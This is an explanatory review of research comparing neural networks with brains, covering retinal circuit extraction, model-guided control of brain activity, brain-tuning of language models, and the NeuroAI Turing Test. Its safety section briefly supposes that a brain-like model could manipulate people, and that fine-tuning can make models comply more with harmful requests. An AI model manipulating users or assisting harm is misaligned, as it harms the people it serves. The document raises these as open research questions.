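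The second algorithm fails because the hidden units don't preserve $T$. The inputs (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4) produce the same hidden activity, although $T$ is 6 for the first and 5 for the second. Choosing the wrong part of the network would also have given a misleading result. Replacing $h_1$ alone makes the network output 9, which neither algorithm predicts. In practice, researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the share of outputs that the algorithm predicts correctly.

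To claim that a brain and a model share this mechanism, researchers would need to show that the same algorithm is an abstraction of both. In the brain, they would have to change the activity of a population of neurons so that one variable takes the value it would have had for a different stimulus, while everything else proceeds as before. Nobody can do this in a person understanding a sentence. Researchers instead choose revealing stimuli, block particular cells with drugs or stimulate tissue electrically, all of which are much less precise than an interchange intervention.

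### Reducing a network to circuits: the retina

One of the most complete attempts to get from a predictive network to a biological mechanism concerns the retina. Light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres lead to the brain. Amacrine cells, most of which are inhibitory, modify the signals on the way. ON cells respond when light increases, and OFF cells when it decreases.

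In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) analysed a three-layer network that some of them had earlier fitted to the firing of salamander ganglion cells in response to natural scenes. They wanted to find out how the network also reproduced the cells' responses to artificial flashes and moving bars, which it had not been trained on.

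#### From 10,368 units to a few

The network's first layer has eight types of unit, each repeated at 36 × 36 positions, which makes 10,368 units. The analysis first divides the ganglion cell's response $r$ into a contribution from each of them:

$$r = \sum_i A_i, \qquad A_i = z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{\alpha s}\, d\alpha$$

Here $s$ is the stimulus, $z_i$ is unit $i$'s filtered version of it, and $F$ is the rest of the network. The integral averages the unit's influence on the response as the stimulus grows from a blank screen ($\alpha = 0$) to full strength ($\alpha = 1$). If a ganglion cell's firing rate were $\max(0,\, 2z_1 - z_2)$, with $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 2$, the contributions would be 6 and −2, which sum to the response of 4. The average is needed because a unit's influence in the real network changes with the stimulus.

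In the second step, the researchers used the simplicity of the stimuli to combine units. A flash that fills the whole screen gives every unit of one type the same input, so they summed the contributions within each type, which reduced 10,368 numbers to eight. A moving bar varies in only one direction, so summing along the other direction leaves 8 × 36 = 288 numbers. In the last step, they kept only the units with large contributions and connected them directly to the ganglion cell. The table gives the resulting circuits.

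| Phenomenon | What ganglion cells do | Reduced circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Latency coding | Fire sooner after a larger change in contrast | Fast excitation from an OFF pathway, cut short by slower inhibition from an ON pathway |
| Motion reversal | Fire a burst at a fixed delay after a moving bar turns back | One cell type produces the burst, and a second trims it more when the bar turns further away |
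| Motion anticipation | Shift their peak activity towards the front of a moving bar | Excitation, with inhibition that suppresses the trailing edge |
| Omitted stimulus response | Fire a large burst when a regular flash fails to arrive | One OFF and two ON pathways with different timing |

The first three circuits agree, at least in outline, with models that other researchers had already built from experiments. This is better evidence than a high prediction score, because the network was not trained to reproduce those circuits. These three circuits still only match what was already known, while the fourth was a new hypothesis.

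#### The omitted flash

After a series of regular flashes stops, some ganglion cells fire at about the time they would have responded to the next flash. Flashes are 100 milliseconds apart at 10 per second and 125 milliseconds apart at eight per second, so this burst has to come 25 milliseconds later after the last flash in the slower series. A plot of the burst's delay against the interval between flashes should therefore have a slope of 1. Earlier models either relied on oscillations that later recordings of bipolar cells didn't find, or shifted the start of the burst but not its peak.

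In the circuit that Tanaka and colleagues extracted, the OFF pathway produces the small responses to the flashes themselves, and the two ON pathways produce the burst. One ON pathway responds early and adds up flashes over a long period, so it contributes more when they come quickly. The other responds late and only to the last flash, so its contribution hardly depends on the rate. The burst therefore peaks earlier after a fast series than after a slow one, where the late pathway dominates.

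#### Comparing the network's parts with real cells

*Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023), a later study by an overlapping team, tested whether the network's internal units resemble real cells. It compared the units with recordings of 43 bipolar and amacrine cells from other salamander retinas. Although the networks were trained only on ganglion cell responses, a recorded cell's best-matching unit correlated with it about as well as its best match among the other recorded cells did. Networks trained from different random starting values gave similar results. This is good evidence that parts of the network correspond to parts of the retina, although choosing the best match from 16 types of unit raises the correlation somewhat. Choosing the best match among recorded cells also raises the correlation used for comparison.

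The network's wiring matches the retina's less closely. Every signal in the network passes through its second layer, whereas real bipolar cells also connect directly to ganglion cells. A single unit in the network can excite some targets and inhibit others, which retinal cells generally don't do. Maheswaranathan and colleagues expect that a network without these differences would need more types of unit.

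Their analysis also revised two of the explanations from 2019. For latency coding, they found that excitation and delayed inhibition interact within both the ON and the OFF pathways, not only between them. This better fits an older experiment in which the OFF pathway still showed latency coding after researchers had blocked the ON pathway. For the omitted flash, they found two OFF pathways and one ON pathway, instead of one OFF and two ON. A reduced model with just those three pathways reproduced the main features of the response, so the three are sufficient in the model. They left testing this in a real retina to future experiments.

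#### A biological test

In *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells is mediated by dynamical inhibitory synapses*, Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024) recorded ganglion cells in isolated mouse retinas before and after adding strychnine, which blocks the inhibitory signals of one class of amacrine cell. With strychnine, the 12 cells they analysed still fired a burst after the last flash, but its timing no longer followed the rhythm of the flashes. The slope of burst timing against flash interval fell from 1.13 to 0.07, so lengthening the interval by 25 milliseconds delayed the burst by only about 2 milliseconds.

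Ebert and colleagues conclude that the 2019 explanation of the timing, which combines two sources of excitation, doesn't fit this result. They propose an inhibitory synapse that weakens with use. During slow flashes it stays strong and delays the burst. During fast flashes it runs low on transmitter and inhibits less, so the burst comes sooner. Their model predicted that the slope would fall by about two-fifths if the series had five flashes instead of 12, because the synapse wouldn't have time to settle. In the recordings the slope fell from 0.84 to 0.69, a smaller drop than predicted.

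The test doesn't settle what happens in salamanders. An earlier study, mostly of salamanders, reported that blocking amacrine cells left the omitted stimulus response intact, but it checked only whether the burst occurred, not whether its timing followed the rhythm. Ebert and colleagues also couldn't stop the synapse from weakening without changing its strength, so their experiment shows that the inhibition is necessary but not that the weakening is. They suggest that the network's units mix the properties of bipolar and amacrine cells. If so, the network might perform the right computation but assign it to the wrong parts.

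#### Why the retina is easier than language cortex

Ebert and colleagues could lay a retina on an array of 252 electrodes, control all its input and apply a drug that acts on one kind of inhibition. Other researchers can record from the cells between input and output, and decades of work have identified the main cell types. A network that models the retina also needs only a few layers, because the retina has few stages of processing.

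Language researchers have none of these advantages. They can't study the whole ability in another animal or apply strychnine to a volunteer's cortex. An fMRI voxel pools excitatory and inhibitory neurons, so fMRI could not have distinguished between the explanations that the strychnine experiment separated. A listener's response to a sentence also depends on memory and knowledge that experimenters don't control. The retina study therefore shows what strong evidence looks like, but it gives little reason to expect that language models will pass a similar test.

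Even in the retina, the training stimuli limit what a network can reveal. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that networks fitted to random flickering checkerboards did not produce the omitted stimulus response. The one they examined closely had no unit like the ON pathway, which helps to produce that response. Their original network also failed to distinguish a moving object from movement of the whole scene until they trained it on films of swimming fish. *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation to natural stimulus statistics* reports that networks trained on random patterns did not accurately predict responses to natural films, or vice versa. A circuit extracted from a network may therefore lack parts of the retina's circuit that the training stimuli never engaged.

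### Using models to control brain activity

A more direct way to test a model is to use it to change brain activity. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo matched units in an image-recognition network to neurons in macaque V4, an intermediate visual area (*Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, *Science*, 2019). They then used the network to design unnatural images that should activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible.

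On average, the neurons responded about 40 per cent more to these synthetic images than to natural ones, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*. Bashivan and colleagues also tried the harder task of activating one neuron in a group of five to 40 while keeping its neighbours quiet. For most of the neurons tested, they could raise the target's activity with little increase in the others, though they describe the control as "not yet perfect". The same network was nearly 90 per cent accurate at predicting responses to natural images but only about 54 per cent accurate for synthetic ones. It therefore modelled V4 well enough to find effective stimuli, but its predictions were still substantially wrong for images unlike those it had learned from.

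Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used activations from GPT2-XL to fit an encoding model to the brain responses of five people who read 1,000 sentences. They then selected 250 new sentences that the model predicted would strongly activate the language network and 250 that it predicted would barely activate it, and showed them to three new people. The first group of sentences raised the response by about 86 per cent relative to ordinary sentences, and the second lowered it by about 98 per cent. Surprisal and how well-formed a sentence was were important determinants of the response, so much of this control may not have required a detailed match between the model and the brain.

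Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) use a method they call generative causal testing to propose what a voxel responds to and then test the proposal. They find the phrases that an encoding model predicts will most activate the voxel, and have a language model summarise what those phrases have in common, such as "food preparation". A language model then writes new stories with passages on that theme, and the researchers scan people listening to them. If the voxel responds more to the passages written for it than to others, that supports the summary. This checks a proposed tuning much better than reading a list of phrases does, because the prediction could fail. But a passage about cooking also mentions kitchens, hands and smells, so the result supports the theme as a whole and not each property in it.

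These experiments affect the brain only through the stimulus. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) intervened in the brain directly. They used networks whose units are arranged on a simulated sheet of cortex to predict how electrically stimulating each site would change object recognition, then stimulated the corresponding sites in two macaques. The stimulation changed the monkeys' choices, and the size of the effect at each site correlated strongly with the prediction. This comes closer than the other control experiments to showing that intervening on corresponding parts of the model and the brain has corresponding effects. However, a current excites a whole patch of tissue, so the experiment tests where object information lies and how it affects choices more than it tests the steps that produce that information.

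### Why control does not identify a mechanism

Successful control shows that a model predicts well in conditions that researchers chose because they were extreme. That rules out models that merely interpolate between familiar stimuli. But the method uses only the model's final prediction. For a predicted response $f(x)$, the best stimulus is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

If two models predict the same response to every stimulus, they select the same stimulus $x^*$, even if their internal mechanisms differ. So the deep network and the enormous single-layer network that Cao and Yamins contrast would control V4 equally well. DiCarlo accepts this in MIT News, where he argues that the models are already useful whether or not anyone understands how they work.

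A model can even succeed at controlling brain activity for the wrong reason. The text-trained models that Toneva's group studied predicted activity in the auditory cortex through word length. An experimenter could use one to pick sentences full of long words, and those sentences would probably raise activity there, even though the model has no representation of sound.

*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) distinguishes what neurons encode, why they encode it and how the circuit does so. Searching for the most effective stimulus shows what a neuron encodes. To learn how the circuit works, researchers need stimuli for which rival mechanisms would produce different responses, and they can use models to find them. Tanaka and colleagues suggest searching for stimuli to which a complex network and a simpler one respond differently. If the brain's responses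 match the complex network's, at least some of the extra complexity captures something real about the brain.

### Whether one network has several explanations

All of this assumes that researchers can identify the mechanism the model uses, but several explanations may pass the same tests. In the earlier example, the network had already combined $a$ and $b$ when researchers looked inside it. Suppose instead that its three hidden units hold $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately, and the output adds them in one step. A researcher can change $a + b$ while holding $c$ fixed, and get 12, or change $b + c$ while holding $a$ fixed, and get 5. An algorithm that computes $a + b$ first and one that computes $b + c$ first both pass every interchange intervention, although the network computes neither sum before it reaches the answer.

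Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks that compute logical functions and are small enough to check exhaustively. Different circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. If this happens in networks this small, finding one circuit that works in a large language model is weak evidence that it is the only one.

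The problem gets worse when researchers allow more flexible mappings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also demonstrated this with language models that had random weights and couldn't identify who receives something in a sentence. With a sufficiently flexible mapping, the models still passed all the interchange interventions for an algorithm that solves this task, because the mapping was in effect computing the answer.

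One reply is to restrict the mapping. Most interpretability researchers use linear mappings, on the assumption that networks represent features as directions. Cao and Yamins base their limit on comparisons between animals, so at least for brains it doesn't depend on this assumption. Restricting the mapping would exclude the random models if they needed a more flexible one, but it wouldn't help with the three-number example, where both mappings are linear.

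Méloux and colleagues consider a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and lets people change it. This is a reasonable standard for correcting a model's errors, but it is less helpful for claiming that a brain uses the same mechanism, since two explanations that work equally well for the model can make different predictions about the brain. In the three-number example, one algorithm implies that the brain combines $a$ and $b$ before using $c$, and the other implies the reverse. Recordings with fine time resolution could show which order the brain uses, if either.

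Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same across different networks and analyses. In the language-model studies they cite, the algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model size, while the components that carried it out changed. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that the individual features of sparse autoencoders varied between runs more than the space they covered. On this view, a claim about the brain should be as abstract as the part of the explanation that recurs. Tanaka and colleagues had raised the same possibility for the retina, where the reduced circuits might be common to many networks even if other details vary.

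The 2019 and 2023 analyses of the omitted flash disagreed about which pathways were ON and which were OFF, but both attributed the timing to a changing balance between two pathways. A cautious researcher might have accepted the changing balance, because the analyses agreed on it, and set aside the cell types. The strychnine results then pointed to inhibition, which neither analysis had identified as the source of the timing. Networks with similar designs and training data can therefore lead to the same explanation even when it is wrong about the animal.

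Such agreement is more informative when the networks are built differently, but the problem remains. Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, trained a network of spiking units to predict natural films about 100 milliseconds ahead. The network also developed latency coding, motion anticipation and responses to omitted stimuli. This suggests that retinas may have these properties because they predict with limited energy. But if networks with such different designs and training can all produce the burst, a model that produces it doesn't identify the retina's circuit. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the brain, which needs independent evidence from the brain.

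## Changing a model's brain alignment and measuring the effects

To test whether brain alignment affects what a model does, researchers raise or lower the alignment and then measure the model's performance. They usually raise it by brain-tuning, which means training the model further on brain recordings. Dan Schwartz, Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe did this with the language model BERT in 2019. More recent studies have asked whether brain-tuned models also improve at other tasks, and one has instead trained models to predict brain activity badly.

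### How brain-tuning works

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, worked with three models that take sound as input: Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each listened to 27 stories, about 6.4 hours of audio. For each person, they followed the same steps:

1. They divided the audio into overlapping 16-second windows and matched each window to the scans, allowing for the delay in the blood signal.
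2. They added a prediction head, which averages the model's outputs over the window and predicts each voxel's response from a weighted sum of the result.
3. They trained the head and the model together on 24 stories, to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded responses.
4. They stopped when the error on two further stories no longer fell, and kept the last story for testing.

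Brain-tuning learns weights that predict voxels, as an ordinary encoding model does, but it also uses the prediction error to update the AI model's own weights.

A text model trained only in this way could become worse at predicting words. Researchers can guard against this by adding the brain loss to the usual language loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \omega_{\text{lm}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}} + \omega_{\text{ba}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ba}}$$

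Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$ measures the error in predicting words and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ba}}$ the error in predicting brain activity. The weights $\omega_{\text{lm}}$ and $\omega_{\text{ba}}$ set the balance between them.

To check that any gains came from the recordings, Moussa and colleagues trained comparison models on the same audio with different targets.

| Training target | What the comparison tests |
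|---|---|
| The same person's scans, with blocks of them shuffled | Whether any brain data would do, matched or not |
| Activations from a larger speech model | Whether another rich target would do as well |
| The audio alone | Whether exposure to the stories is enough |
| Activations from text models (GPT-2 and Llama 2) | Which tasks benefit from information about the text |

### Gains in speech models

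Brain-tuning raised the average normalised score in language regions by about 30 per cent for Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, so a score of 0.20 would become 0.26. Training on shuffled scans or on the larger speech model's activations lowered the score, which suggests that the gain depended on having the right recordings. Whisper's score in these regions did not rise significantly, and neither did any model's score in the primary auditory cortex.

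The match in language regions also came to depend less on simple properties of sound. Moussa and colleagues removed from the activations everything they could predict from such a property, for example which speech sounds occurred, and measured how far the brain score fell:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{B_o-B_r}{B_o}$$

where $B_o$ is the original score and $B_r$ the score after removal. If the score falls from 0.30 to 0.12, $R$ is 60 per cent. Brain-tuning reduced $R$ in language regions for all three models.

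The brain-tuned models also did better than the originals on five of six tasks, including transcribing speech and identifying spoken words, but not on recognising emotion. The models trained on the audio alone performed about as well as the originals, so exposure to the stories doesn't explain the gains. The brain-tuned models improved even though the recordings added less than 0.7 per cent to the training data.

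Moussa and colleagues' conclusion that the models improved at handling meaning is less clearly supported. The largest gains came in detecting which speech sounds a recording contains and in sorting sentences by phonetic type. They treat these as tasks that benefit from meaning because training on text models' activations also improved performance on them. But those activations also contain information about spelling and word identity, either of which could help a model identify sounds. Most of the task scores are also averages over all the layers, which can rise because the weakest layers improve, even if the best layer, which an engineer would choose, does not.

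Brain-tuning substantially improved Whisper's encoder on the tasks without significantly raising its match with language regions, which also complicates the link between brain alignment and performance. The brain recordings may have helped by making the encoder rely less on simple sound properties, or in some way that has little to do with making it more brain-like.

### Training models to predict the brain badly

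If a language model's performance depends on its brain alignment, removing that alignment should make the model perform worse. Merlin and Toneva tested this on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (ICLR 2026). They gave each model one head for predicting words and another for predicting brain activity, and put a gradient reversal layer between the brain head and the rest of the model.

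The reversal layer passes activations forward unchanged, but flips the sign of the training signal on its way back. The brain head therefore learns to predict the recordings as well as it can, while the rest of the model changes in whatever direction makes this harder. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the weights $\theta$ in the rest of the model change as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\omega_{\text{lm}}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}}{\partial\theta} - \omega_{\text{ba}}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{ba}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

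The minus sign inside the brackets reverses the brain loss, which was the negative of the squared correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Squaring is useful because a correlation of −0.5 contains as much information about the recording as one of 0.5, so the model can minimize the reversed loss only by bringing the correlation to zero.

Merlin and Toneva used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. Their control models were trained the same way, including the reversal, but with the scans in shuffled order. They counted a comparison only if the misaligned model was significantly worse than the control at predicting brain activity but not significantly different at predicting words in a held-out part of the text. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the models for six of the eight people met both conditions.

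They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering syntax, semantics, morphology, discourse and reasoning. In each test, a small classifier predicts a linguistic property from the model's activations, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. A model wins if its classifier does significantly better than the other model's. If the control wins in three of a participant's four training runs, its win score for that task and participant is 0.75.

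| Model and recordings | People for whom brain prediction fell significantly | Control's overall advantage | Areas with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | p < 0.001 | All five |
| BERT, *Moth* | 6 of 6 | p < 0.01 | Syntax, semantics |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | p = 0.055 | None |
| GPT-2, *Moth* | 3 of 6 | Inconsistent | None |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | p < 0.001 | Syntax, semantics |
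| Llama, *Moth* | Unclear | p < 0.001 | Syntax, morphology |

The entry is unclear because Merlin and Toneva report a significant fall for eight people in a dataset that has only six. Across all six combinations, the control won significantly more often overall, but not in any single area after correction for multiple tests.

These results show how consistently the misaligned models did worse, but not by how much. Any significant difference counts as a win, so a model that scores half a point lower on every task could have the same win rate as one that scores ten points lower.

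Merlin and Toneva attribute the inconsistent GPT-2 result to the weaker removal of brain information, which is plausible because brain prediction fell significantly for only three people. Leaving out the people for whom removal failed is reasonable for studying what successful removal does, but it keeps only the models that the training changed most, and the training may also have damaged those models in other ways. The evidence would be more convincing if it included everyone and showed that the models whose brain prediction fell more also lost more linguistic ability.

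### Whether the models needed the alignment or the information

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that brain recordings reflect linguistic properties of the text, so removing the information in a model that predicts the recordings also removes information about those properties.

Suppose a voxel responds more strongly when the subject of a sentence is alive. Gradient reversal would tend to erase this property from the activations, so a classifier would do worse on the test that requires it to detect living subjects. The researchers could have caused the same damage without brain data, by using a list of labelled nouns to erase the property. Some tests involve even simpler properties. The syntax group, for instance, includes sentence length, which accounted for part of the match between GPT2-XL and the brain in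 the reanalysis by Feghhi and colleagues.

The control models can't rule this out. Shuffled scans have no stable relation to the text, so the reversal removed little linguistic information from the controls. A better control would lose as much linguistic information as the misaligned model, but of a kind that doesn't predict brain activity. If the misaligned model still did worse, that would be some evidence that brain-predictive information is especially useful.

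The experiment also gives some evidence against a broad claim that brain alignment is necessary, because the misaligned models predicted words about as well as the controls. This evidence is also limited, because Merlin and Toneva tested word prediction only on text from the same stories, and a real difference could easily fail to reach significance with at most eight people per dataset.

The researchers also trained brain-tuned versions, without the reversal, and these beat the controls in all six combinations (p < 0.001). But the brain-tuned models differed from the controls both in having correctly matched scans and in skipping adversarial training, which could have harmed the controls. For GPT-2 and *Harry Potter*, the brain-tuned models predicted brain activity significantly better than the controls for only two of eight people, yet they did clearly better on the linguistic tests. Compared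 with the original, untuned models, they had a significant overall advantage in four of the six combinations. That comparison avoids any harm from reversal but doesn't control for the extra training. Models tuned on shuffled scans without reversal, like those in the speech study, would have controlled for both.

### Using brain recordings to improve reasoning

Training data can also come from brain regions outside the language areas. Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, used fMRI recordings of ten people solving 70 logic problems. The problems used invented words and names so that knowledge of the world wouldn't help. In a typical problem, participants had to decide whether a conclusion followed from three statements about who is slower than whom.

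Xiao and colleagues first measured how well ten language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, predicted activity in brain regions associated with deductive reasoning. The average score was about 76 per cent of the ceiling across all the problems, but only about 27 per cent within each of the two types of problem. Much of the higher score arose because brains and models both respond differently to the two types. The paper describes these scores as shares of explainable variance, but the percentages are ratios of correlations. Squaring them gives shares of about 58 and 7 per cent.

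To improve a model's reasoning, they looked for problems that the model got wrong and a participant got right. They fitted a regression $W$ from the model's activations $x$ to that person's voxels, then found the change in the activations that would make the predicted brain response more like the recorded one, $y$:

$$g = \nabla_x S(Wx,\,y)$$

where $S$ is a measure of similarity. If $S$ were a simple dot product, $g$ would be $W^\top y$, the recorded response translated back into the model's activation space.

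In one experiment, Xiao and colleagues pushed the activations in this direction while the model was answering. For six models, they could correct every wrong answer, and recordings worked with smaller changes than random data did. The perfect success rate was easier to reach because the only possible answers were "true" and "false", the procedure stopped as soon as the answer was correct, and a problem counted as solved if any participant's recording worked. Individual participants' recordings worked 52 to 86 per cent of the time. When the researchers applied a similar procedure to answers that were already right, it made 1.6 per cent of them wrong under the smallest limit on the size of the change and 36.6 per cent wrong under a limit eight times as large.

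The better test is whether training with the recordings helps on new problems. Xiao and colleagues compared ordinary training on the correct answers with training that also rewarded similarity to the recordings. Adding the recordings raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points across the ten models, with gains ranging from 0.5 to 6.4 points. The paper's headline gain of up to 13 points comes from one model, Mistral-7B, on a type of reasoning absent from the training problems. That gain is the difference between the best of five runs with the recordings (83.7 per cent) and the best of five without them (70.5 per cent), which makes it more sensitive to luck than a difference between averages.

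Training with random numbers in place of the recordings also worked better than ordinary training, though by significantly less, so part of the benefit came from the extra training objective rather than the brain data. The researchers also adjusted the brain-guided method for particular models, for example by changing the similarity measure or leaving out three participants, while ordinary training had no equivalent settings. Even so, the advantage over random data is reasonable evidence that the recordings contributed something.

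Training did not consistently raise the standard brain score, so that contribution was not a general increase in brain alignment. Xiao and colleagues present the recordings as guidance for correcting errors. They point out that a more accurate model need not resemble people more closely, since the participants got about 14 per cent of the problems wrong. Their results support using brain data as a training signal but don't show that more brain-like models reason better.

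### Robustness in vision

Vision researchers had already sought a safety-related benefit from brain data. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers both to recognise objects and to match electrode recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. Networks that matched the recordings more closely made errors more like people's and were harder to fool with adversarial images, which contain small changes meant to mislead a network. The benefits extended to images of a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings.

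Later evidence suggests that the link is weak across networks in general. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks. The average match with neural recordings explained at most 13 per cent of the differences in robustness, a correlation of about 0.36, so a high overall brain score is a poor guide to which model is hardest to fool. Some individual benchmarks, especially those concerned with texture and shape, predicted robustness much better. The study compared existing models and did not change any model's alignment, so it doesn't contradict the macaque experiment.

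Hoak and colleagues also had to exclude seven networks with a built-in simulation of the primary visual cortex, because their set of attacks would not run on these networks. They suspect that earlier studies used weaker attacks and so overestimated the networks' robustness.

Making a network robust doesn't necessarily make it more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* tested nine networks trained on adversarial images and found them no closer to macaque visual cortex than ordinary networks. Networks may also gain only limited robustness from copying neurons. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) reports that neurons in the primate visual system were about as easy to disrupt as units in robustly trained networks. If so, the robustness of human vision may depend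 on how the brain combines the activity of many neurons, or on later processing.

### Whether brain-aligned models would be safer

The main argument that brain-aligned models would be safer concerns how they would handle new situations. Developers can give a model only a limited number of examples of good conduct. A nurse who is told not to share patients' records will also know not to discuss them in a crowded lift. If a model represents situations as people do, it may extend instructions in the same way, whereas a model with very different categories might follow an instruction's wording but not its purpose. People might also find a human-like model's mistakes easier to anticipate.

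This is a sensible argument about understanding, but understanding doesn't determine how a model behaves, as the earlier example of lying illustrates. Human brains produce deception and cruelty as well as kindness. Training a model to represent beliefs and feelings as people do could make it better at helping people or at manipulating them.

Most of the available recordings are also a poor source of information about values. Researchers usually brain-tune language models on the responses of language and auditory regions to stories. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*, the language network showed almost no response while people solved logic problems. If the network contributes so little to reasoning, its responses probably contain little information about how people weigh a promise against a temptation. Even with recordings from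 more relevant regions, someone would have to decide whose brain to use, because researchers typically tune a separate model for each participant.

The closest test so far is *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024), which trained versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on brain recordings of people making moral judgements, on a set of moral questions called ETHICS, or on both. Adding the recordings did not reliably improve the models' answers. RoBERTa's average score rose from 79.0 to 80.6 per cent, but DeBERTa's fell from 64.1 to 52.9 per cent. Results varied widely between runs, and some averages came from only three or four runs.

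The training also didn't make the models more brain-like. DeBERTa's brain score was 0.271 before training and 0.273 after training on both sources, and the other models' scores fell slightly. The experiment therefore can't show whether greater brain alignment would improve moral judgement. Karpov and colleagues suggest that larger datasets might help. Even a positive result would not have shown that the models behave better, because ETHICS only tests whether a model can classify actions as right or wrong.

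No published study appears to have measured honesty, compliance with harmful requests or any other aspect of value alignment after brain-tuning. The claim that brain-tuning makes models safer is therefore untested.

A test would need controls, because ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained a Mistral model on Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, and found that its answers to harmful requests became more toxic on average and more variable. Suppose a model complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests before brain-tuning and 15 afterwards, while a version tuned on shuffled brain scans complies with 18. Brain-tuning looks harmful compared with the original model but slightly protective compared with the shuffled-scan version, which is the proper control. Researchers would also have to repeat the test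 several times, since the same model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time.

Most of the models in these studies are too small or too limited for such a test.

| Study | Size of models | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Moussa and colleagues | About 90 million parameters | Speech tasks |
| Karpov and colleagues | 108 to 864 million | Classification of actions as right or wrong |
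| Merlin and Toneva | About 110 million to 1.2 billion | Linguistic information in activations |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Deductive reasoning |

The largest models with downloadable weights now have about a trillion parameters, roughly 800 times as many as Llama-3.2-1B, and developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish their parameter counts. BERT and the speech encoders also don't hold conversations, so they can't lie to a user or agree to a harmful request. Deployed assistants have been trained extensively to follow instructions and refuse some of them, and nobody knows how brain-tuning would interact with that training. The chat models that Xiao and colleagues trained would suit a first test. The researchers checked that these models had kept their general knowledge, mathematics and programming skills, but did not report whether the models had become more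 or less likely to deceive people or help them cause harm.

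## Deciding whether alignment has been achieved

Brain-tuning can bring a model closer to a brain, but without a standard for how close is close enough, a higher score doesn't show that the model is aligned. One possible standard is that the model must resemble a person's brain as closely as another person's brain does. Another is that it must beat demanding controls on several kinds of evidence at once.

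### The NeuroAI Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its behaviour from a human's. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose judging its internal representations as well. A model passes their test if, on both counts, it differs from individual brains no more than those brains differ from one another. Yamins and Nayebi treat the test as a clear statement of their field's goal, though Nayebi helped devise it.

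The usual noise ceiling is calculated from repeated recordings of the same person, so any stable difference between people counts as something the model has failed to explain. Feather and colleagues argue that researchers should also always report the similarity between brains, and not only in a supplement.

Let $X_i$ be the recordings from individual $i$, $X_m$ the model's activity for the same stimuli, and $\mathcal{M}$ a measure of distance. The test compares two sets of distances:

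$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

A statistical test, such as a rank-sum test, then checks whether both sets of distances could come from the same distribution. The model passes if the p-value is at least $\alpha$, a threshold chosen in advance, and if a summary such as the difference in means doesn't show that the model's distances are systematically larger.

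With four people, there are six distances between people and four between the model and a person. In this invented example, model A passes and model B fails.

| Comparison | Distances | Mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.30, 0.34, 0.36, 0.40, 0.42, 0.46 | 0.38 | |
| Model A and each person | 0.33, 0.37, 0.41, 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Model B and each person | 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

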